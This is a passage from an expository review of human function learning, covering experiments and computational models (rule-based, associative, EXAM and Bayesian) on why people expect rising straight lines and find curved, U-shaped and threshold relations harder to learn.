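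In the other experiment, de Klerk and Vroon taught three groups of eight people a J-shaped relation, a reversed J or a U. The J was easiest to learn and the U hardest, which is the order the progression hypothesis predicts if the relations looked like their names. A rising line would partly fit the J, which would rise more than it fell. It would fit the reversed J poorly until the learner changed the line's direction, because that relation would fall more than it rose. It would give no lasting help with the U, which would rise and fall equally.

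Individual learners may not progress smoothly from a line to a curve. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, Byun found evidence that people change their hypotheses abruptly from one trial to the next. If people switch suddenly from a line to a curve, but at different times, the group average will still show the bend growing gradually.

### Using a curved rule

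People also have trouble applying a U-shaped rule, even when they don't have to discover it. In Brehmer's 1971 experiment, people assigned numbers to lines by rule, and they were less skilled with a U and an inverted U than with either linear rule. So some errors in a learning experiment may come from people who know the shape of the relation but can't follow it accurately.

Part of the reason may be geometrical. To use an inverted U, a person has to judge how far the cue is from the turning point, and the curve is steep at the ends. The example used here follows the rule

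criterion = 50 − 10(cue − 3)²

Someone who sees a cue of 5 but judges it to be 4.9 will answer 13.9 on the curve, when the correct answer is 10. On a straight line covering the same range, from 10 to 50, the same misjudgement produces an error of only 1 point. A person who sees the cue and knows the rule equally well in both cases will therefore make larger errors with the curve at the ends of the range, but smaller ones near the top, where the curve is almost level.

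Brehmer, Kuylenstierna and Liljergren found something similar in 1974 in people who were learning from feedback. They asked 128 high school and university students to say which relation they thought was present, and compared these beliefs with the rules implied by the students' predictions. Holzworth reports that the match was closer for linear beliefs than for nonlinear ones. This could mean that students followed nonlinear rules less closely, or had only a rough idea of the curve they were describing.

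In 1972, Deane, Hammond and Summers explained poor performance in nonlinear tasks by distinguishing between knowing the rule and applying it consistently. Whether lack of knowledge or poor application does more to lower performance is unsettled. Sheets and Miller attributed the difficulty to lack of knowledge because their students failed to detect the nonlinear pattern accurately. In a 1973 experiment, Brehmer had 54 pairs of undergraduates learn tasks with one linear and one nonlinear cue, and varied how much each cue mattered. They learned the systematic features of the task equally well in every condition, but their achievement was lower when the nonlinear cue mattered most because they used the cues less systematically. The findings may differ because Brehmer's students worked in pairs, so one could tell the other about the curve, which would help them find the rule but not apply it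 consistently.

In a second experiment by Brehmer in 1973, with 48 pairs, students gave nonlinear cues less weight than linear ones, and less still when they used both kinds together. They also did worse when only the nonlinear cue was relevant than when only the linear one was, and worse when both cues were relevant than when one was. The drop in weight fits the earlier calculation that a person could do fairly well by relying on the linear cue alone.

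Some of these effects may have come from the partners. In the larger experiment, students gave too much weight to what their partners told them and too little to the feedback. In the other experiment, students who had at first used only the valid cue began to use an irrelevant one when their partners relied on it. The low weight on nonlinear cues could therefore partly reflect compromise between two people, so Brehmer's weights can't be taken as those of a person learning alone.

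The best way of thinking about a curved cue may also depend on noise. For a 1973 dissertation, Earle gave people 90 trials to learn two cues, one irrelevant and the other with an inverted-U relation to the criterion. Earle told some participants to answer quickly from graphs and others to reason slowly from numbers, with pencil and paper. The slow reasoners did better when the criterion was perfectly predictable, but the quick ones did better when a little noise lowered the highest possible correlation to .95. Perhaps the slow reasoners took small random errors as evidence against a correct rule. Because the groups differed in their instructions, their materials and the kind of information they used, we can't tell which of these made the difference.

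### U against inverted U, and outright failure

These experiments do not establish whether a U or an inverted U is harder to learn. Brehmer's 1971 results put both below the two linear rules, and Holzworth's summary gives no difference between them. Sheets and Miller found a difference in how well students learned the linear part of the task, but this doesn't rank the two shapes. A rising line matches the second half of a U and the first half of an inverted U, so expecting one can lead to different mistakes without making either relation harder overall. Koh (1993), in *Induction of combination rules in two-dimensional function learning*, cautions that the comparison between linear and U-shaped relations rests mainly on experiments with numbers or line lengths, and may not hold for other kinds of cue.

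Most of this work also makes it hard to tell how often people fail completely, because group averages combine those who learned the relation with those who didn't. An average error about halfway between perfect performance and complete failure could mean that everyone learned half of the curve, or that half of the people learned all of it and the rest learned none.

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, looked at individuals as well as averages. Over 200 trials each, 108 students learned how the amount of an unknown substance affected arousal. The relation was linear, exponential or an inverted U, with no random error. The cues ran from 30 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and the students answered on a 250-point scale. Errors were largest for the inverted U at first, but by the end they had fallen to about 2.4 points for all three relations. Always giving the average answer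 for the inverted U would have produced an error of about 8.5 points, so the students had clearly learned more than the average answer.

The slow start may have been due as much to that level as to the shape. A student who began by filling the answer bar to the same proportion as the cue bar would have been about 15 points too low on average with the linear relation, but about 74 points too low with the inverted U. So the early gap between the curves is weak evidence that people find it difficult to learn a relation that changes direction, although it agrees with other experiments' results.

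After training, the students saw new cues without feedback, including some below 30 and some above 70. Of the 36 who had learned the inverted U, 29 continued the curve downward at both ends and five did so only at the low end. The other two reused the answers they had learned for old cues, so their responses formed flat steps. They had apparently memorised pairs, though their performance within the trained range would not have shown this. Even the 29 who continued the curve at both ends did not lower their answers enough. Their answers at the extremes averaged about 63 and 81, while the correct answers were near the bottom of the scale.

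The students did not need to know there was a relation to find. In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 new participants only to learn each pair as it came, and changed the story to one about a growth hormone and plant height. After 60 trials, their errors on the inverted U averaged 4.95 points, compared with 4.79 at the same stage of the first experiment. Their answers to new cues were also similar.

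Earle's results are much less favourable. In a 1970 experiment with 40 male students, Earle first trained some for 60 trials on a linear cue and others on a nonlinear one, then put them in pairs on a task in which both cues were equally valid. Those who had practised the linear rule could not learn to use the nonlinear cue from the task alone. Pairs in which one partner already knew the nonlinear rule adapted significantly better. Earle's 1973 finding that people needed someone to tell them the form of a falling rule also held for U-shaped and inverted-U rules.

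DeLosh's students had one cue, perfectly reliable feedback and no earlier rule to give up, whereas Earle's had two cues and had just spent 60 trials learning a linear rule. Training on the nonlinear cue did not create the same obstacle, since students who had it could learn the linear cue without a partner's help.

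## Curved and threshold relations that never change direction

A rising straight line is a better first guess for a relation that rises throughout than for one that changes direction. In the earlier table of shapes, a line rising from the lowest criterion value to the highest is off by an average of 4.6 points for the curved relation and 7.2 for the threshold relation, compared with 16 for the inverted U. A learner who expects a rising line starts with the right direction and only has to learn where the criterion rises quickly and where slowly. Even so, people usually find a rising curve harder to learn than a rising line.

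### Five rising relations

Byun compared a straight line with four curves. Two were power functions, in which the criterion depends on the cue raised to a fixed power. One rose more and more slowly, like a square root, and the other rose faster and faster, like a square. The third curve was logarithmic, rising steeply and then levelling off gradually, and the fourth was logistic, an S shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Busemeyer and colleagues report that errors were smallest for the line, followed by the slowing power function, the accelerating power function, the logarithmic curve and the logistic curve.

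People answered too low where a curve was concave (its slope was decreasing) and too high where it was convex (its slope was increasing). A straight line produces the same errors, as the table shows for the two monotone curves used earlier.

| Cue | Curved relation | Line through its ends | Error | Threshold relation | Line through its ends | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
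| 2 | 26 | 17.5 | −8.5 | 11 | 20 | +9 |
| 3 | 34 | 25 | −9 | 12 | 30 | +18 |
| 4 | 38 | 32.5 | −5.5 | 49 | 40 | −9 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Byun's participants had learned something about the curves, but their answers were flatter than the curves at the bends. Blending the answers for neighbouring cues would produce the same pattern. With an S-shaped relation, this means answering too high in the lower half and too low in the upper half, so the answers rise less steeply through the middle than the true relation does.

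A straight line is also harder to correct when the relation is a threshold than when it is curved. Raising the line by 5.5 points reduces its average error on the curved relation from 4.6 to 3.5. Moving it up or down does not reduce its average error on the threshold relation, because the errors have opposite signs on the two sides of the jump.

Byun's ranking applies to five particular curves and may not hold for every curve of the same type. For example, a power function with an exponent of 1.1 is almost straight, and so is the middle of a logistic curve. Busemeyer and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the logarithmic and logistic relations to their greater curvature, which is probably the safest interpretation.

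The difficulty can also disappear with practice, as it did for the exponential curve in the experiment by DeLosh and colleagues. But people may not extend what they have learned about a curve beyond the cues they have seen. Byun found that people tended to fall back on their prior knowledge when they predicted outside the trained range, even after learning the relation very well.

### From the line to the curve

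In 1969, Summers, Summers and Karkau gave people far more practice. They showed undergraduates slides of simulated blood cells that varied in two ways and asked them to judge the cells' age. Each of four groups of 16 learned a single relation, which was linear, multiplicative or exponential. Holzworth reports that the students tended to use a linear rule at first. Over 640 trials they made more and better use of the nonlinear part of the task, and by the end their answers generally matched the relation they had been taught more closely than the alternatives.

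In the multiplicative relation, the criterion is one cue times the other, so it rises in a straight line with either cue as long as the other stays the same. The slope depends on the value of the other cue. Raising the first cue from 1 to 5 adds 4 to the criterion when the second cue is 1, and 20 when the second cue is 5. Students who started with a linear rule on this task had to learn that the cues interact, which is a different problem from learning the curve in the exponential relation.

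Busemeyer and colleagues describe the same progression for S-shaped relations with a single cue, citing Sawyer's *Hypothesis sampling, construction, or adjustment* (1991). People's answers at first correlated more highly with a straight line than with the true curve, but the correlation with the curve grew steadily until it was higher.

These correlations distinguish poorly between a line and a monotone curve, because the two correlate highly with each other. In the table above, the line correlates .93 with the curved relation. Answers exactly halfway between the two would correlate .98 with both. A learner whose early answers look linear by this measure may therefore already have partly learned the curve.

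### J-shaped relations

A J-shaped relation is a rising line with a bend added, and whether it ever changes direction depends on how large the bend is relative to the slope. Suppose the cue goes from −2 to 2 in steps of 1, and the criterion is 10 times the cue plus a multiple of the cue squared. If the multiple is 2.5, the criterion takes the values −10, −7.5, 0, 12.5 and 30, and never falls. If the multiple is 5, the values are 0, −5, 0, 15 and 40, so the criterion falls at first and then rises.

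De Klerk and Vroon found in 1974 that a J was easier to learn than a reversed J or a U, which fits the idea that people find the slope first and add the bend later. J shapes are harder to explain with Brehmer's theory, also from 1974, that learners try out rules from a ready-made list. The rules Brehmer had studied were the rising line, the falling line, the inverted U and the U. A person with only those four rules can treat a J as a line or as a U, but can't combine the two.

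Brehmer tested this in 1975 with two groups of ten undergraduates. Each group had to learn a J-shaped relation with a correlation of .90 between cue and criterion, but the two relations combined the straight line and the bend in different proportions. A high score would have been weak evidence that students had learned the curve, since a straight line correlates .96 with the first J in the example above and .86 with the second. Brehmer therefore also examined the rules students described and their predictions for seven cue values. Holzworth reports that the students could learn J-shaped relations, contrary to the theory.

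Brehmer suggested that people may have J-shaped rules on their list that earlier studies had not been extensive enough to reveal, or that they may construct rules as they go instead of choosing from a fixed set. The first explanation keeps the theory but weakens it, because if the list grows whenever people learn a new shape, the theory no longer predicts what they can't learn. The two groups' descriptions and predictions were also very similar despite the different mixes. Perhaps the students had learned the rough shape of a J but not the exact proportions.

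### A curve that people learn faster than a line

The main challenge to a general preference for straight lines comes from three experiments in Koh and Meyer's *Induction of Continuous Stimulus-Response Relations* (1989), published as a journal article in 1991. On each trial, the participant saw two vertical bars 2.5 to 75 millimetres apart and pressed a key twice. The time between the presses was the answer. For eight of the 12 distances, two beeps then marked the correct duration, and the screen showed whether the answer was too long or too short, with a score for accuracy. The other four distances had no feedback and tested whether participants could apply what they had learned to new cases. Participants completed five sessions of 720 trials each.

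In the first experiment, the correct duration was a power function of the distance, with an exponent of about a third, so doubling the distance lengthened the correct duration by about 26%. The six participants' responses were close to the correct durations in the first session, and they did as well on the distances without feedback as on those with it.

The second experiment used a logarithmic relation, and the third used a straight line:

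duration = 453.5 + 10.9 × distance

Participants made systematic errors on both relations in the first session. With the logarithmic relation, their answers were too short for medium distances and too long for short and long ones. With the linear relation, they made the opposite errors. The errors shrank over the five sessions, and by the last one answers on the linear task were close to correct. According to the summary in *Multivariable Function Learning* (Price, Meyer and Koh, 1992), people's first answers looked like a power function whichever relation they had to learn.

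The third experiment provides the strongest evidence because participants curved a relation that was actually straight, an error that flattening can't explain. The experiments were small, and the claim that people learned the power function faster depends on comparing separate experiments. But the errors on the other two relations went in opposite directions, as expected if people were trying to fit a power function to both. A difference between groups of students can't easily explain that pattern.

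A logarithmic scale shows what the power function has in common with a straight line. On an ordinary scale, equal distances stand for equal differences, so 10 is as far from 20 as 20 is from 30. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 10 is as far from 20 as 20 is from 40. Taking logarithms of a power function gives

criterion = k × cue^b

log(criterion) = log(k) + b × log(cue)

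The second line is the equation of a straight line with slope b. In the example below, the cue is multiplied by 4 at each step. The power function has an exponent of 1/2, and the straight line has the same end points.

| Cue | Power function | Change from previous row | Straight line | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 4 | 200 | × 2 | 133 | × 1.33 |
| 16 | 400 | × 2 | 267 | × 2 |
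| 64 | 800 | × 2 | 800 | × 3 |

To someone who thinks in ratios, the power function seems regular, because quadrupling the cue always doubles the criterion, while a straight line seems curved. If this person gets the ends of a linear relation right and assumes a constant ratio, they will answer 200 and 400 in the middle, where the correct answers are 133 and 267. Participants in Koh and Meyer's third experiment also gave answers that were too long in the middle.

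A straight line avoids this problem if the criterion is a multiple of the cue, because it is then a power function with an exponent of 1 and is straight on both scales. Koh and Meyer's line was hard to learn because it had an intercept of 453.5 milliseconds.

### What "linear" means

Koh proposed in 1993 that the same preference for straight lines explains both sets of findings, because in some tasks people first convert the cue and the criterion to a logarithmic scale. The type of cue alone doesn't determine which scale they use, since both sets include experiments with line length. Koh thought the type of response might matter. People may think in differences when they answer with numbers or line lengths, perhaps because they practise mental addition more than multiplication. They may think in ratios when they answer by timing a movement, perhaps because physical laws about distance and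 time are often power functions.

Koh's own experiments extended the finding to two cues. Participants saw lines that varied in length and angle and tapped out a duration for each. When the correct duration was the product of two power functions, which becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale, five students were close to their final accuracy within 300 trials. When the correct duration was the sum of two linear functions on the ordinary scale, answers were at first biased towards the product.

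This account could explain too much. Any relation that never changes direction becomes a straight line on suitably chosen scales, so whichever relation people found easiest could be called linear. The claim that people find linear relations easiest is therefore informative only if the scales are chosen independently of the learning results. They could be based on how strongly people perceive each quantity. S. S. Stevens found that perceived intensity generally follows a power function of physical intensity, but RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* gives line length as a case where the exponent is 1, and Koh notes that the exponent for duration is also close to 1. If people perceive both quantities in proportion to their physical size, distorted perception doesn't explain why their responses curved when Koh and Meyer taught them a straight-line relation.

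An experiment by Price and colleagues suggests that the right scale may differ from cue to cue. Three students predicted how long a ball would take to roll down a slope, given the slope's length and angle. The true time depends on the square root of the ratio of length to the sine of the angle. The students used length almost correctly from the first session, and the exponent for length in their answers averaged .48 over all five sessions, close to the correct .50. Their use of angle was biased at first and improved with practice. In their early answers, the logarithm of the predicted time was almost perfectly linear in the sine of the angle, but it should have been linear in the logarithm of the sine.

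Byun's result, that people learn a line faster than a power function, therefore applies to bars on a screen, and Koh and Meyer's applies to bars and timed key presses. The finding that relations that change direction are hard to learn depends less on the choice of scale. A change of scale that keeps the values in order can stretch or squeeze an inverted U, but the criterion will still rise and then fall.

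### Predicting a quantity and finding a cutoff

Of Byun's five relations, the logistic curve was the closest to a threshold and the hardest. People had to predict a quantity at every point along it, so they made errors wherever their answers were flatter than the curve. Many real decisions about thresholds are less demanding. A doctor deciding whether a reading is high enough to treat needs to know only which side of a cutoff it falls on, and can be quite wrong about the rest of the curve.

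Suppose an event becomes more likely as a cue rises from 1 to 6. The table gives its probability under a threshold relation and a linear one.

| Cue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 10% | 15% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Straight line | 10% | 26% | 42% | 58% | 74% | 90% |

If the threshold relation is true and a person believes in the straight line, their probability estimates will be off by an average of 16 percentage points. But if they only have to say whether the event will happen, the best answer under either relation is "no" for cues up to 3 and "yes" from 4 upward. If all six cues are equally common, a person answering this way will be right 90% of the time, as often as someone who knows the true probabilities.

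The jump should also make the cutoff easier to find, even though sharp bends make a quantity hard to predict. At a cue of 4, the event happens 85% of the time under the threshold relation, so a handful of trials will usually show that "yes" is the better answer. Under the straight line it happens 58% of the time, and a learner would need roughly 20 times as many trials for equally good evidence.

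The shape of the relation matters even for a yes-or-no question. The learner still has to find where the jump is, and a cutoff in the middle of the range will fail if the jump is near the top. The shape also matters when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a wrong "yes" is four times as bad as a wrong "no", a person should say "yes" only when the probability is above 80%. Under the threshold relation, that includes cues 4, 5 and 6, but someone who assumes a straight line will accept only 6.

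Busemeyer and colleagues distinguish function learning, in which the criterion changes smoothly with the cue, from category learning, in which the correct response changes abruptly. A steep logistic curve is smooth by this definition, so results about it belong to function learning, even if it looks like a step.

In 1965 Björkman used both kinds of task with a ball rolling down a chute. When people estimated how long the ball would take, their answers were distorted towards the square of the true time, and training did not make them more accurate. They did learn to sort the times into categories, even by watching without being told whether they were right. This is the most direct sign in the older literature that people can learn to classify a quantity they can't learn to estimate, although the sorting may involve more than one cutoff.

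Howell and Emanuel's 1968 experiments had less encouraging results. They asked 64 undergraduates in one experiment and 40 in another to tell apart two populations of meter readings. According to Holzworth, feedback was the only information people used consistently, and the readings seemed only to hinder them. Evidently, people don't always use a cue well even with a single scale and two possible answers. How sharply the populations differed would matter a great deal, since readings that overlap heavily give feedback as weak as that from the straight line in the table.

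The claim that people learn thresholds slowly therefore holds for predicting a quantity but not for yes-or-no judgments. The evidence for slow learning comes mainly from Byun's logistic curve and from people's general tendency to flatten bends. Li and Steyvers's participants judged only whether an AI's answer was right, and they adjusted to shifted confidence scores within 50 rounds, even though the relation between confidence and accuracy was close to a step.

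## Why people expect a rising straight line

People who have to learn a falling line, a U or a rising curve often begin with answers that would suit a rising straight line. Psychologists have three main accounts of this. Brehmer thought that people have a ranked stock of rules and usually try the rising line first. Busemeyer and colleagues found that a network of simple associations makes similar errors if it starts by giving the cue's value as its answer. More recent Bayesian accounts treat the expectation as the probabilities people assign to different relations before they see any data. Each account mostly predicts which relations are harder to learn, but all three assume the preference for rising lines without explaining it.

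### A ranked stock of rules

In Brehmer's 1974 theory, learners pick a rule, predict with it for a while and pick another if it fails. They are more likely to pick a stronger rule than a weaker one. A learner facing an inverted-U relation would probably start with a rising line, then perhaps try a falling one, and reach the right shape only later. In this theory, then, learning is slow because people spend time on wrong rules.

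Brehmer measured a rule's strength separately from how quickly people learn it, to avoid a circular explanation. Holzworth summarises five experiments with 108 undergraduates and 32 high school students. In the first three, Brehmer had people estimate and produce relations so that he could compare the rising line, the falling line, the U and the inverted U. The rising line was more available to them than the falling one, and relations that change direction were the least available. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reports Brehmer's finding that people think linear relations are much more common than nonlinear ones. People also tended to offer a linear relation when they had no data or context.

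In the fourth experiment, people learned the four relations at rates consistent with these strengths. In the fifth, people reported the rules they were testing, which came up in the predicted order. These reports are the most direct evidence for the theory, because slow learning alone could have other causes. But they may make the search for a rule look more orderly than it was, because someone who vaguely senses that the middle answers should be higher may lack the words to describe a curve and report a straight line instead.

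An experiment by Brehmer, Kuylenstierna and Liljergren also supported the theory. It combined the four relations with two levels of cue validity, and students said which relation they thought was present. The earlier measurements of strength predicted the relative frequencies of the four rules. This seems a stricter test than predicting only their rank order, and the students were learning from feedback.

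### When a rule fails

Busemeyer and colleagues object that Brehmer never specified how people reject a rule, or how they choose the slope and height of the line they are testing. With noisy feedback, how people reject rules largely determines how fast they learn. For example, if a falling relation has a correlation of −.80, and the cue and the outcome both have a standard deviation of 10, normally distributed random errors have a standard deviation of 6. A learner who drops any rule that misses by more than 12 points has about a 31% chance of keeping the correct rule for 25 trials. With a limit of 18 points, that chance is about 93%, and the learner still drops a rising line of the same steepness after only three or four trials on average.

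A learner with the higher limit would soon try the falling line. Real students take much longer, so they must tolerate very large misses, forget them, or go back to rules they have already rejected. Going back would slow them down a great deal. For example, if the four rules have strengths of 60, 25, 10 and 5, and learners pick each one in proportion to its strength, the average number of tries needed to reach the weakest rule is between three and four for learners who never repeat a rejected rule, and 20 for those who pick from all four every time. Brehmer's theory predicts which relations people learn first, but without a rule for rejection it is compatible with almost any speed of learning.

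Seow, of Carnegie Mellon University, points out that in this theory people first find a suitable rule and then learn its parameters. An individual's performance should therefore jump when they find the right rule, whereas most later models predict gradual improvement. Seow reports preliminary evidence of such jumps, and Byun found abrupt changes of hypothesis too. In a 1974 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Norman had 40 undergraduates learn rules for combining two movements and say on each trial which of four rules they thought was correct. Norman concluded that people test one rule at a time and learn its form all at once.

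### A network that learns associations

Busemeyer and colleagues wanted to know how much of this a learner could do without rules. Their associative learning model is a network with one input node for each possible cue value and one output node for each possible answer. A connection with an adjustable weight joins every input node to every output node. In their simulations, the input nodes covered cue values from 0 to 1 in steps of .01.

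A cue activates the node for its own value most strongly and nearby nodes less strongly:

input activation = exp(−(distance from the cue / width)²)

Busemeyer and colleagues set the width at .05. A cue of .40 therefore gives the node at .40 an activation of 1, the node at .45 about .37 and the node at .50 about .02. This spread of activation to similar cues helps the network learn continuous relations and makes it flatten bends. The correct answer activates a pattern of the same shape, centred on its own value.

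To make a prediction, the network multiplies each input activation by the weight of the connection and adds up the results at each output node. The more active an output node is, the more likely the network is to choose that answer. After feedback, it adjusts every weight:

change in weight = learning rate × input activation × (feedback activation − output activation)

The term in brackets is the error, so the weights stop changing when the outputs match the feedback. Because of the input activation, most of the change happens at nodes close to the cue. Busemeyer and colleagues used a learning rate of .07.

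Suppose the network starts out repeating the cue, with each input node having a weight of 1 to the output node with the same value and a weight of 0 to all the others. The true relation is negative, and the correct answer is 1 minus the cue. When the first cue is .40, the network outputs about .40, but the correct answer is .60. The table shows what happens to two of the connections from the input node at .40.

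| Output node | Old weight | Feedback activation | Output activation | Error | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −.07 | .93 |
| .60 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +.07 | .07 |

The connections from nearby input nodes change in the same direction, but by less. For example, the weight from the node at .45 to the output at .60 rises by about .026. These small changes add up because many input nodes contribute to each output. If the cue of .40 appears again, the output at .40 will have an activation of about .56 and the output at .60 about .44, so the average answer will be about .49. The trial changes the outputs for a cue of .45 by about 61% as much, and has almost no effect on the outputs for a cue of .60.

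A network that starts with all its weights at zero has nothing to unlearn. After the same trial, only the output nodes around .60 would respond to a cue of .40, so the next answer would be about right. Such a network learns rising and falling lines equally fast because the two tasks differ only in how the output nodes are labelled. Reversing the labels, so that .10 becomes .90, .20 becomes .80 and so on, turns a rising line into a falling line with the same cues and answers, but every activation, error and weight change stays the same.

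People learn rising lines faster than falling ones, so Busemeyer and colleagues had to build the expectation of a rising line into their network. They set its starting weights so that it began by repeating the cue, and it then reproduced the gap in learning speed in Naylor and Clark's data. In this model, the starting weights account for the whole gap.

The starting weights could represent either a belief that outcomes rise with cues or simply a habit of answering with something like the cue, which Slovic's 1974 results suggest is important. Busemeyer and colleagues also had to choose different starting weights for different tasks. A network that started by repeating the cue failed to reproduce Byun's order of difficulty for five rising relations. It succeeded when they replaced the starting line with one that ran from the lowest criterion value to the highest. For a task in which people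 predict a patient's activity from the dose of a sedative, they suggest starting with a falling line, which would make the falling relation easier than the rising one. This flexibility is reasonable, since labels do change what people expect, but it means the model can't predict anything about direction until someone supplies the expectation.

### Answers outside the trained range

The plain network handles new cues well if they lie between the trained ones. Beyond the trained range, its answers drift back to the line it started with. Because the students in their experiment mostly continued the relation they had learned, DeLosh and colleagues gave the network a new way of producing answers and called the result the extrapolation-association model (EXAM).

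EXAM learns in the same way as the plain network. When a new cue appears, it first picks a trained cue to match it with, usually a similar one. It then retrieves its answers for that cue and a neighbouring one and draws a straight line through them. If the new cue lies between trained cues, EXAM reads the answer off the line between them. If the new cue lies above them all and EXAM matches it to the highest trained cue, it continues the line:

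new answer = answer at the highest trained cue + slope × distance beyond that cue

For the inverted U, the correct answer was 210 − (cue − 50)²/12, and training covered cues from 30 to 70. The correct answers are about 191 at a cue of 65 and 177 at 70, so a straight line through them falls by about 2.9 per unit of the cue. Extended to a cue of 100, the line gives about 89, while the correct answer is about 2. The students also lowered their answers much less than the curve required.

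Other models learn polynomial rules, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the cue, its square and higher powers. When DeLosh and colleagues trained such models on a curve that rises and levels off, the models' predictions eventually turned downward, while people's answers continued to rise. A quadratic can fit a flattening curve over part of its range, but it eventually has to turn downward.

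EXAM uses straight lines both in its starting weights and in the way it extends a relation. It matches people's average answers well, but it can't extend a relation as a curve, and Lucas and colleagues note that people sometimes can. It also fits poorly with Byun's finding that people fell back on prior knowledge outside the trained range. Byun concluded in 1995 that none of the major models explained this adequately, but thought that extending a model in which rules compete looked promising. The plain network drifts back to its starting line, which is closer to Byun's result, while EXAM is closer to the result of DeLosh and colleagues. Perhaps people rely on prior knowledge when it is strong, and otherwise extend what they have just seen.

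### Expectations as probabilities

The Bayesian account asks what an ideal learner would conclude from the data, given some initial beliefs about which relations are likely. For any two relations, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under the first relation / probability under the second)

Lucas and colleagues gave their model four kinds of relation: rising lines, falling lines, quadratic curves and other smooth relations. Their initial probabilities were in the ratio 8 to 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, or about 88%, 11%, 1% and 0.1%. If the data are equally probable under a rising and a falling line, the rising line remains 8 times as probable as the falling one. For a quadratic curve to become as probable as a rising line, the data must be 80 times as probable under the curve as under the line.

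These odds explain why people lean towards rising lines when they have little evidence, but not why they go on doing so for so long. Suppose a cue has a validity of −.60, like the stronger negative cue in Schmitt and Dudycha's experiments. Suppose also that a learner knows how large the random errors are, and knows that the true relation is either a falling line or its rising mirror image. If the cues and errors are normally distributed, each trial multiplies the odds in favour of the falling line by about 3 on average. Two trials are enough to cancel odds of 8 to 1 against it, and six or seven would cancel 1,000 to 1.

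Schmitt and Dudycha's students had 150 trials and still made little use of the cue. They also had a second cue and did not know the size of the errors, so they could not have learned as fast as this ideal learner. But the difference is too large for any plausible initial odds to explain. People must also learn much less from each trial than an ideal learner would, perhaps because they forget earlier trials or attribute too many of their misses to chance. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their model unrealistically assumes perfect memory of each trial.

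### Rules and similarity together

Brehmer's learners use rules, while the network generalises from similar cases. Lucas and colleagues show that, for a large family of problems, these are two descriptions of the same calculation. Suppose a learner believes that the relation is some straight line, with its height and slope both uncertain. If the height and slope are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the covariance between the outcomes at two cue values is

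1 + first cue × second cue

For cues of 1 and 3 the covariance is 4, so a high outcome at one suggests a high outcome at the other. For cues of −2 and 2 it is −3, so a high outcome at one suggests a low outcome at the other. A learner could use these covariances to make the same predictions without working out the equation of a line. The learner would be using a form of similarity, but one in which distant cues can be very informative.

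Someone who believes only that the relation is smooth would use a different measure of similarity, one that shrinks as the cues move apart, much as activation does in the network. Examples close to a new cue would then matter most and distant ones hardly at all. Statisticians call this general method a Gaussian process. Li et al. (2023) note that it makes learners' expectations explicit, including those about linearity, symmetry and smoothness.

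Lucas and colleagues compared their model's errors with people's on 13 tasks. The data came from *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation* (McDaniel and Busemeyer, 2005), which was also the first paper to give rule-based models explicit learning mechanisms. The table shows how closely the errors of four models correlated with people's. The first column of figures pools all the experiments, and the second averages the correlations within each experiment.

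| Model | All experiments pooled | Within experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Associative network | .83 | .99 |
| Polynomial rules | .45 | .97 |
| Bayesian, all four kinds of relation | .89 | .96 |
| Bayesian, smooth relations only | .93 | .96 |

The models' within-experiment figures are nearly the same. Their pooled figures differ more, but those also depend on how well each model predicts differences between experiments, which had different procedures and amounts of training. More importantly, the Bayesian model whose prior favored only smooth relations did at least as well as the one whose prior strongly favored rising lines. None of the 13 tasks used a falling line, so a model could do well without favoring rising relations over falling ones. The comparison supports a general account of why curves are hard to learn, but gives little reason to think people start with odds of 8 to 1.

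Lucas and colleagues also based the initial probabilities partly on the known order of difficulty that the probabilities were meant to explain, although they did not adjust the numbers to fit these data. The ratio of 8 to 1 came from an experiment designed to measure people's expectations without asking about them.

### What happens when people learn from each other

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky published that experiment in 2007. It worked like a game of telephone. The first person in a chain learned to predict the height of one bar from the width of another, with 50 trials of feedback. That person then made 50 predictions without feedback, and the next person received those predictions as the correct answers. Nobody knew their answers would go to someone else. The 288 undergraduates formed 32 chains of nine, and the first person in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a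 U or random pairs.

By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, including 20 of the 24 that had begun with something else. Three chains ended with a falling line; two of them had started with one and the third with random pairs. The remaining chain had not settled. Lucas and colleagues point out that falling lines tended to survive longer than the other starting patterns. Some people in the middle of a chain gave answers that lay partly on a rising line and partly on a falling one, as if both relations held at once.

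A simple case shows why the end of a chain might reveal what people expect. In this case there are only two possible relations, and everyone starts with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the rising line. The feedback leaves each person somewhat uncertain, and each adopts a relation with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. People are then eight times as likely to abandon a falling line as a rising one. If they abandon the falling line 40% of the time, they will abandon the rising line 5% of the time. In chains that start with a falling line, the share still producing one will be 60% after one person, about 16% after five and, after nine, close to 11%, the probability that people gave the falling line before they saw any data.

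This reasoning depends on how people choose between relations. Suppose the feedback is so poor that someone still believes the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of a rising line. A person who chooses in proportion to these odds will produce a rising line about 89% of the time, but one who always chooses the more likely relation will do so every time. Chains of people who always choose the more likely relation would make the expectation look stronger than it is. If people remember few of the 50 pairs and fill the gaps by matching the size of the response bar to that of the cue bar, the chain will also drift towards a rising line, even if nobody has any belief about the relation.

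When Lucas and colleagues ran their own model in chains, it also moved towards rising lines, but more slowly than people did. They suggest that people may move faster because they expect rising lines more strongly than the model does, or because they dismiss some of the points as anomalies. The model's ratio of 8 to 1 came from the human chains, so ending up with the same result as those chains is only weak evidence for the model. Its match to the intermediate stages is better evidence, particularly the mixtures of rising and falling lines, which EXAM did not produce.

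### Training order and exceptions

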